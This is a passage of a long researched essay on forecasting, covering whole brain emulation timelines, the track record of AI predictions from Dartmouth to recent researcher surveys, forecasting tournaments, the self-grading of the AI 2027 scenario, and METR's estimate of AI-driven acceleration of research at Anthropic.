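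Markram's optimism may also have helped the project win funding. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who wasn't involved, doubted that it would have been funded without some "ridiculously ambitious goal". Weapons contractors had the same incentive to overpromise. A forecast made in a funding proposal is therefore weak evidence of what the forecaster would say with nothing to gain.

Newer projects use similar language for a different goal. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people, collected over five years. The scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields, and can't pick out single neurons. The project could succeed completely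 without producing an emulation, so a forecast of a "digital human brain" by the early 2030s could be right or wrong depending on what the phrase means.

### The mouse connectome gets cheaper

Estimates for one part of the work have fallen very quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published a report on what it would take to map all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. The proofreading estimate was so high because a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check a fly neuron but may need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches.

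In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program that traces neurons and rejects implausible shapes, such as two cells wrongly joined. It learned what neurons look like from thousands of examples that people had checked. Schons reports that PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. On the Wellcome figures, that would lower the cost of proofreading from $7–21 billion to roughly $90–260 million.

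Researchers were also pursuing the same result through expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size so that ordinary light microscopes can show the synapses. The research organisation E11 Bio adds combinations of proteins that give each neuron its own colour code, which makes neighbouring cells much easier to tell apart. If either approach works at full scale, proofreading will no longer be the main cost.

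Schons now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, though later in the same essay he says the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions. Counting from the date of each estimate, the expected completion date has moved from as late as 2040 to about 2031. The main American programme aims to scan only a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and to have the equipment ready for a complete map by 2033.

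A human connectome is much further away. To map a whole brain for about $1 billion, the full cost per neuron must fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. Proofreading alone recently cost about $1,000 per rodent neuron, so reaching one cent for a human would require costs to fall by a factor of at least 100,000. The cost per neuron fell by a factor of about 165 in the nearly 40 years between the first worm map and recent maps of small animals. Automated tracing could make the next fall much faster, but imaging and storage must get cheaper too.

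Faster tracing may have little effect on the date of emulation. In Sandberg's model, the neuroscience consists of tracing a brain and finding out how to turn the traced brain into a working model. If the second part takes longest, finishing the tracing early does not bring emulation any sooner. The best argument for a larger effect, which Sandberg himself makes, is that better scans would probably speed up the neuroscience. With cheap maps of many animals' brains, researchers could compare wiring with recorded activity and test which details matter.

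### Flies that walk but cannot learn

An international team published the largest complete brain map so far, that of a male fruit fly, on September 3, 2026. It covers 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Unlike the earlier map of a female fly's brain, it includes the nerve cord that carries signals to the legs and wings. WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026) reports that the map contains 124 million connections and that seven electron microscopes produced the images in a year.

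Tracing the neurons in the male map took much more effort than imaging them. It required 44 person-years, or about 28 minutes per neuron, assuming 1,800 working hours a year. The first version of the female map took 33 person-years for about 139,000 neurons, or 26 minutes each. By this rough measure, human labour per neuron had not fallen. However, the male map was largely finished by 2025, so most of the work was done too early to benefit from the newest tracing software. The next large map will be a better test of the predicted reduction in labour.

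Simulations built on these maps have done surprisingly well. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the female map to model a whole fly brain. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses times a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in real flies. A forecast that assumed this result would require detailed measurements of every neuron would have been too pessimistic.

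*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that the wiring gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong or slow each synapse is, or how easily each neuron fires. The Berkeley group also tested only a few behaviours, and most of the virtual brain was silent during them. Flies are a favourable case because their brains are wired similarly from one fly to the next, and learning shapes their behaviour less than it does in mammals.

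In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a similar brain model to a virtual body that walks, turns and cleans its antennae. *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), by Nexithon Technologies, points out that the model has no plasticity. Its connections don't change with experience, so it can't form memories. By the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues, the lack of plasticity alone rules it out as an emulation.

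After the male map came out, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault checked the demonstrations whose code he could find, and most lacked a working loop from the senses through the brain to the muscles. In some, a separate trained program produced most of the behavior. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on a single song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw.

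Lifelike movement is poor evidence that a brain has been emulated. For *The digital sphinx* (2026), researchers at the University of Washington connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They fed signals from the body into the worm's neurons and trained an artificial neural network to turn the neurons' output into leg movements. The virtual fly walked like a real one, even though the worm's brain did not evolve to control legs. A company could therefore announce a convincing "emulated fly" within a few years without solving any of the biology. Scoring a forecast for this milestone would require testing whether the model's neurons behave like real ones, including when some of them are switched off.

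### Schons's dates

In 2026, Schons, who led work on the 2025 report, gave his own forecast dates. He based them on dozens of conversations with experts and on guesses from technological trends, and he calls them optimistic.

| First convincing emulation | Date | Cost | Margin for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or young zebrafish | In three to eight years | About $100 million | Not given |
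| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, ten more years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, also gave three to eight years for emulating a fly or zebrafish brain, and a few decades for a human one. The institute was describing the 2025 report, which one of its scientists co-wrote, so its figures aren't independent support.

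The record on small animals gives some reason for caution about the first date. If a forecaster knew only that nobody had emulated the worm in the 40 years since its connectome appeared, the rule for long-unsolved problems would give a 17% chance of success in the next eight years. Counting from 2011, when Dalrymple began, raises the chance to 35%. Both figures are probably too low for a fly or a fish, because effort has grown and tools have improved so much, and a team can already record most of a young zebrafish's brain. But both are well below the confidence that "three to eight years" suggests.

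The forecast date for an emulated mouse depends on finding a substitute for complete recordings of brain activity. The best current method records about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that a whole mouse brain needs 14 billion measurements a second, and a human brain about 17 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues found that recording capacity had grown about a hundredfold since 2008. At that rate, it would reach a whole mouse brain around 2050 and a human brain in the mid-2070s, though physical limits may stop the growth before then. An emulated mouse in the 2030s is possible only if researchers learn to infer most of what neurons do from their structure and molecules. Schons calls that approach speculative and says surprisingly few people are exploring it.

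His date for human emulation also requires costs to keep falling. He estimates that at current prices for microscopes and storage, and with proofreading almost fully automated, the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, more than his figure for the entire emulation. He doubts that AI will shorten the schedule by much, because many of the steps must be done in sequence and involve handling tissue, where the speed of chemical processes limits the work.

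The three milestones come in sequence, so a delay to the fly or fish would probably delay the mouse and the human as well. Schons makes the later dates conditional on success with a small brain, and he expects human emulation in the late 2040s if every stage goes well. Adding his own margin of 20 to 50 years moves that to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Sandberg's median of 2064 falls between the optimistic date and that range. The margin is about as long as the forecast period, or longer, and allows only for delay. These dates are for a generic human brain built from many people's data, since Schons regards copying one person's memories and personality as a further and more speculative step.

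## Published predictions and expert surveys about AI, 1956 to 2023

Few people have predicted a date for whole brain emulation, but AI researchers have published forecasts since the 1950s, and many of the dates they predicted have passed.

### Dartmouth, Simon and Minsky

In 1955 four researchers, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Ten people would spend two months working out how to make machines use language, form abstract concepts, solve problems that only humans could solve, and improve themselves. The organisers thought "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems", according to *AI prediction case study 1*. The 1956 workshop gave artificial intelligence its name, but machines that use language fluently took more than sixty years to arrive.

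The organisers' biggest mistake was to underestimate how hard language would be for computers. Computers could already do calculations that few people could manage, so nothing suggested that understanding an English sentence, which any child can do, would be much harder. Their machines also had very little memory. The IBM 701, designed by one of the organisers, Nathaniel Rochester, held 73,728 bits, or about nine kilobytes. Anyone hoping to reproduce intelligence on such a machine had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

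Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal would have seemed the most reliable forecast of its time, because its organisers had built working computers and programs and had divided the problem sensibly into parts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who criticised the field in the 1960s, was much closer to the truth. One reader of the case study compared the proposal to a project estimate adjusted to fit the deadline and budget.

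The best-known dated predictions came from Minsky and Herbert Simon, another founder of the field. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original texts of these and other early forecasts.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome by 2026 | Problem the forecaster missed or thought small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | The computing power needed to search enough moves |
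| Simon, 1960: machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | Not yet for much physical work | Seeing and moving in untidy surroundings |
| Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Arguably the mid-2020s, for intellectual work | Getting from small demonstrations to large problems |

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov forty years after Simon's chess forecast, according to *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*. Many early researchers had believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess, so even a correct forecast of its win would have been little help in predicting general intelligence.

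Simon's 1960 forecast was less extreme than it sounds. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage over machines in work that needs flexible movement in rough surroundings, and in some face-to-face services. But he attributed that advantage to relative cost, when nobody knew how to build a machine that could do such work.

Minsky's students and colleagues discovered the problem with his forecast during the 1970s. Danny Hillis, who arrived at Minsky's laboratory in 1974, remembered that general intelligence had seemed close. A few years later, researchers had many new methods that worked in demonstrations but not on larger, more complicated problems.

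A more famous Minsky forecast is probably not genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains errors. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot as fit to explore the moon when it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

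Other early forecasters changed their dates or refused to narrow them. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed the date back sixteen years, to 1994, give or take ten years. In 1977 McCarthy said AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years".

Such quotations also make the field look more optimistic than it was. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The median answer was therefore between 1992 and 2022, which was too early, but much less so than Simon's prediction of 1980.

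### A database and a misread column

For their 2012 study, Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. The dates often differed by fifty years or more, but 34 (36%) were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts had made very similar predictions, which suggested that expertise did not help. In 2016 AI Impacts found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet, which recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, not whether the forecaster was an expert. The 62 predictions they counted as expert relied on someone's unexplained expert judgement, while most of the other 33 relied on models, arguments or other grounds. Ray Kurzweil and at least four others appeared in both groups, and the "experts"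 included Darrach, the *Life* journalist. Sotala agreed that this must have happened, but he and Armstrong had already repeated the finding in their 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh.

Armstrong then regrouped an edited version of the data by who had made each prediction.

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
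| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. They may have known more about the problem, but people who think AGI is close are also more likely to choose to work on it. Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) makes a similar point about an earlier survey, in which AGI researchers were the group most willing to reply.

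The corrected data still can't show which group forecast better, because the groups are small and their members made predictions in different decades. The predictions also aren't independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one such collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one writer's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

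### "Always 20 years away" and other rules

The database gives some support to the common joke that AI is always 20 years away, but nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the 16-to-25-year range. Armstrong and Sotala also noted that 15 failed predictions had shown the same pattern as the rest, and took this as a bad sign for newer forecasts. The comparison is weak because it excludes nearly all the long forecasts, whose dates had not yet passed.

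In the largest surveys of AI researchers, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the expected wait for machines that could do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. This decline is inconsistent with the claim that researchers always predict AI to be the same number of years away.

The rule works better for smaller milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared the dates that researchers gave for the same 32 tasks in 2016 and 2022. The dates would have moved six years later if researchers had predicted the same wait both times, and not at all if they had kept their original dates. The median change was three years.

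Another rule is that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps between AI's predicted arrival and the forecaster's expected death had been spread evenly over fifty years, about a fifth would have fallen in that ten-year window by chance, so the data don't support the rule.

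### Three large surveys of AI researchers

Collections of published predictions overrepresent people who like making them, whereas a survey can reach researchers who would never have published a date. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to everyone who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which was extended to six conferences and journals.

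Some respondents were asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others were asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, whether or not anyone adopted the machines. The dates in the table come from averaging the respondents' probability curves.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
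| Respondents | 352 | about 740 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| All tasks, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so the last two dates should be close to the first two. In 2023 the 50% dates were 69 years apart. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job that machines would be among the last to take over. As in the experiments on unpacking a task, thinking about difficult cases may have led them to give later dates.

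A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, and the other half gave the chance that it would be reached within a fixed number of years. In 2023 the first method put AI that can do all tasks 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues average them. Their published date of 2047 combines estimates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

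In 2016, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to do all tasks in 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected this in 74 years. By 2023 the gap between Asia and the rest of the world was 11 years. Respondents' seniority and number of citations made little difference to their predictions in 2016, which is further evidence that the predictions didn't come from detailed knowledge of the remaining problems.

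Surveys that define human-level AI differently are hard to compare with these. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, defined it as machines that could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. Machines should reach that standard sooner than one that covers every task, because the hardest tenth doesn't count.

The predicted date for AI to do all tasks moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey, which took place just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The wider sample doesn't explain this larger shift, because researchers from the original two conferences gave similar answers to the rest. The dates for the 32 specific tasks, which were nearer milestones, however, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. Respondents may have expected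 progress to speed up later, but a change in general mood would produce the same result.

### The short-range milestones

Nobody can yet score the predicted dates for AI doing all tasks, but the predicted dates for many of the smaller milestones have passed. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had reached ten of the 32 milestones by February 2023, compared with about nine implied by the 2016 respondents' probabilities. Multiplying or dividing all their predicted waits by 1.5 would have made the forecasts less accurate.

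The 2016 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every event a 50% chance. But someone who knew only that ten of the 32 events would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. The researchers had judged the overall pace well, but the score is weak evidence that they knew which tasks AI would master first, although Levermore's rounding of their probabilities did worsen it.

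Alexander also found the 2016 forecasts impressive. Six milestones had come sooner than expected and six later, and AI could write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the predicted year. But that prediction comes from only one of the survey's two ways of asking the question. Grace and colleagues combine both, which gives 2026, three years too late. The next table uses the combined dates.

| Milestone | 2016 median date | When AI reached it | Error |
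|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | About right |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years too late |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2024 | 2022 | 2 years too late |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years too late |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 | 25 years too late |
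| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by early 2023 | At least 3 years too early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | Not by 2025 | At least 3 years too early |

The forecasts for text and code were a few years too late, and those for mathematics were decades too late. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best student had scored 90. The 2016 respondents also expected that AI would not prove theorems good enough for top journals until about 2060. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 far exceeded that standard, although Alpöge guided part of the search and the milestone requires AI to prove such theorems routinely and alone.

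Forecasts for robots were too early. By 2025, several companies had shown robots folding clothes, but the robots were slower than a practised person. Forecasts for games were mixed in accuracy, and some of the misses may reflect laboratories' lack of interest. Respondents estimated when a leading laboratory could reach a milestone within a year if it tried. Few laboratories have a reason to spend a year on Angry Birds, so graders who look for public results may count some feasible tasks as failures.

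The 2022 survey did much worse. By early 2023 AI had reached nine milestones sooner than the respondents' median dates and none later. It had reached three of these before the survey. Respondents expected AI to win at poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten champions in 2019. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years. The order respondents expected barely correlated with the actual order.

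Alexander suspects that researchers give roughly the same estimates whenever they are asked: a few years for tasks that sound easy, five to ten for medium ones and about fifty for hard ones. Those estimates happened to fit the pace of progress in 2016, but by 2022 many of the "medium" tasks were months away. If he is right, the 2016 estimates did well partly by luck, and it would have been a mistake to trust the same group more because of them.

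The 2023 survey added harder tasks, and at least one of its dates already looks far too late. Respondents gave their longest estimate for any of the 39 tasks, 27 years, for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help. They expected a robot to be able to wire a new house in 17 years. Three years later, Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but nobody had publicly shown a robot wiring a house. Humans gave some guidance on the Riemann proof, so it may not strictly meet the milestone, but a further wait of 24 years now seems very unlikely.

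The Dartmouth organisers and the 2023 respondents both judged how hard a task would be for machines by how hard it is for people, which is a poor guide. The organisers expected language to be manageable for machines because people find it easy. Nearly seventy years later, the respondents expected mathematics to take longest because people find it hard.

### Self-driving cars

Automated driving was demonstrated unusually early for a physical task. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the trip, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. Ten years later, five vehicles with nobody on board finished a 132-mile race across the Nevada desert on a course closed to ordinary traffic.

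Company leaders then began to promise dates. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised to have cars without steering wheels in taxi services by 2021, and Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Tesla missed its date, and Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022.

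Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. By that standard, Brin's prediction was about three years too early. If cars with a safety driver count, his timing was roughly right, because Waymo began offering such rides to selected families in 2017.

The remaining problem was rare events, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a mattress falling off a lorry. A demonstration mostly covers ordinary driving, so it reveals little about them. Rare events also make safety slow to prove. American roads have very roughly one death for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet with the same true rate would have a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a death (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), so developers would need about that many miles without a death to be 95% confident that their cars' rate was lower.

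In early 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The technology clearly worked there, but Waymo was still expanding city by city. Other companies had less success. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise taxis in 2024, a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Tesla started a small taxi service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in each car.

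Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that self-driving vehicles might replace millions of driving jobs over the coming decade, and their respondents expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job by 2027. Truck driving was the only one of the four occupations in the surveys whose expected wait did not clearly shorten between 2022 and 2023. In 2025 the company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. Matching human drivers on one motorway route is much easier than matching them on every road in all weather, so the 2027 date is probably too early.

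## Forecasting tournaments and graded AI forecasts

Grace's team chose respondents for their knowledge of AI, regardless of forecasting skill, and did not reward accuracy. Tournament organisers also recruit people for their forecasting record, score the forecasts and reward accuracy.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Of these, 89 were experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, and 80 were superforecasters, people selected for an excellent record on short-range forecasting questions. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy because they wanted to see whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds.

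By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned AI tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group gave to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
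| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave the four results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. But progress in language models was behind all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The superforecasters' figures imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen if the results were independent, but the chance could be as high as 2.3% if a single advance was enough for all of them.

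The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. So a general distrust of new technology can't explain their low forecasts for AI.

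Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both formulas tend to do well on such questions. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but no more accurate than the trend formula.

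### Eighteen months of forecasts

The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Later forecasters had seen ChatGPT, but many still predicted slower progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had joined the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025. The panel is a three-year survey that regularly collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

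One of the questions uses a measure called the time horizon. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a given rate, such as 80%.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
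| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
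| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024), 7% by the end of 2027 (Todd) | September 2026 |

Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but they were more than three years ahead of that path. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who had read a leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. But he worked out that rule after seeing the results, and it's easy to be right with a range that spans a year.

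Todd is also grading his own forecasts. In early 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so a finding that progress was faster than expected supports his earlier case. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and he judged several informal statements to be "on track" before their dates had passed. Of his five formal forecasts, he counts three as within his stated range and two as misses that underestimated progress. One of the three, that the leading companies' annualised revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, may yet prove too high. The large errors on mathematics don't depend on his judgement, because readers can compare the 32% and 94% figures themselves.

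Forecasts in another scored survey were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Respondents' forecasts were too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60% against an actual 72.6%), and for the cybersecurity test Cybench, by 20 percentage points. Their forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs (88% against an actual 81%).

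That survey looked only one year ahead, and respondents answered at about the time OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Even so, they expected a higher score for the end of 2025 than Todd later expected for the end of 2026, which suggests that the pace could have been forecast.

### AI 2027 graded by its own writers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had previously worked at OpenAI, and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028, and those of other team members ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. A co-author explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers could treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about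 four in five plausible futures would be slower.

In February 2026, two of the scenario's writers checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They gave each measure a pace, where 100% meant that progress matched the scenario and 50% that it was half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%, then revised it to about 75% in July. At 65%, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months in reality, and at 75% it takes about 16.

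The figure depends on how the writers combined the measures. Grouping similar predictions gave 58 to 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. One measure had two possible scores because the original time-horizon graph contained an error. Progress was slightly faster than the curve they had meant to draw (1.04) but much slower than the one they published (0.66).

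In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction at the end of 2025, and by the following September the gap had widened. According to Todd, Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the scenario's figure of $38 billion for the largest AI company. One of the clearest misses was the prediction that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, found no sign of this.

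Most forecasters had predicted slower progress than occurred, whereas this scenario predicted faster progress. That doesn't make its writers too optimistic overall, because if progress should be slower than the scenario in four out of five futures, then 65 to 75% of the scenario's pace is roughly what they should have expected.

They have also changed their dates often, in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median from about 2070 in 2018 to about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 later that year and 2027 by the end of 2022, although he wasn't always forecasting the same milestone. By January 2026 the group had moved its dates later, as the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines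 Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Other forecasters changed their dates at the same times. Among the public forecasts collected in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, only Todd's moved earlier during 2025, and everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They were reacting to the same news, so their agreement supports a date less than the same number of independent judgements would.

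### The METR estimate and the move to 2027

The largest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had let METR examine internal data and interview employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took more than eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews.

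METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. In the main published measurement, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

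METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, as Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

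1. Capabilities grow through larger training runs and through better methods. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, the labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
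3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure has to be higher still, perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. The match is encouraging, but people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, and step 2 relies on a very simple economic model.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on November 10 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By their definition, it arrives when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They call the METR assessment the biggest reason for the change.

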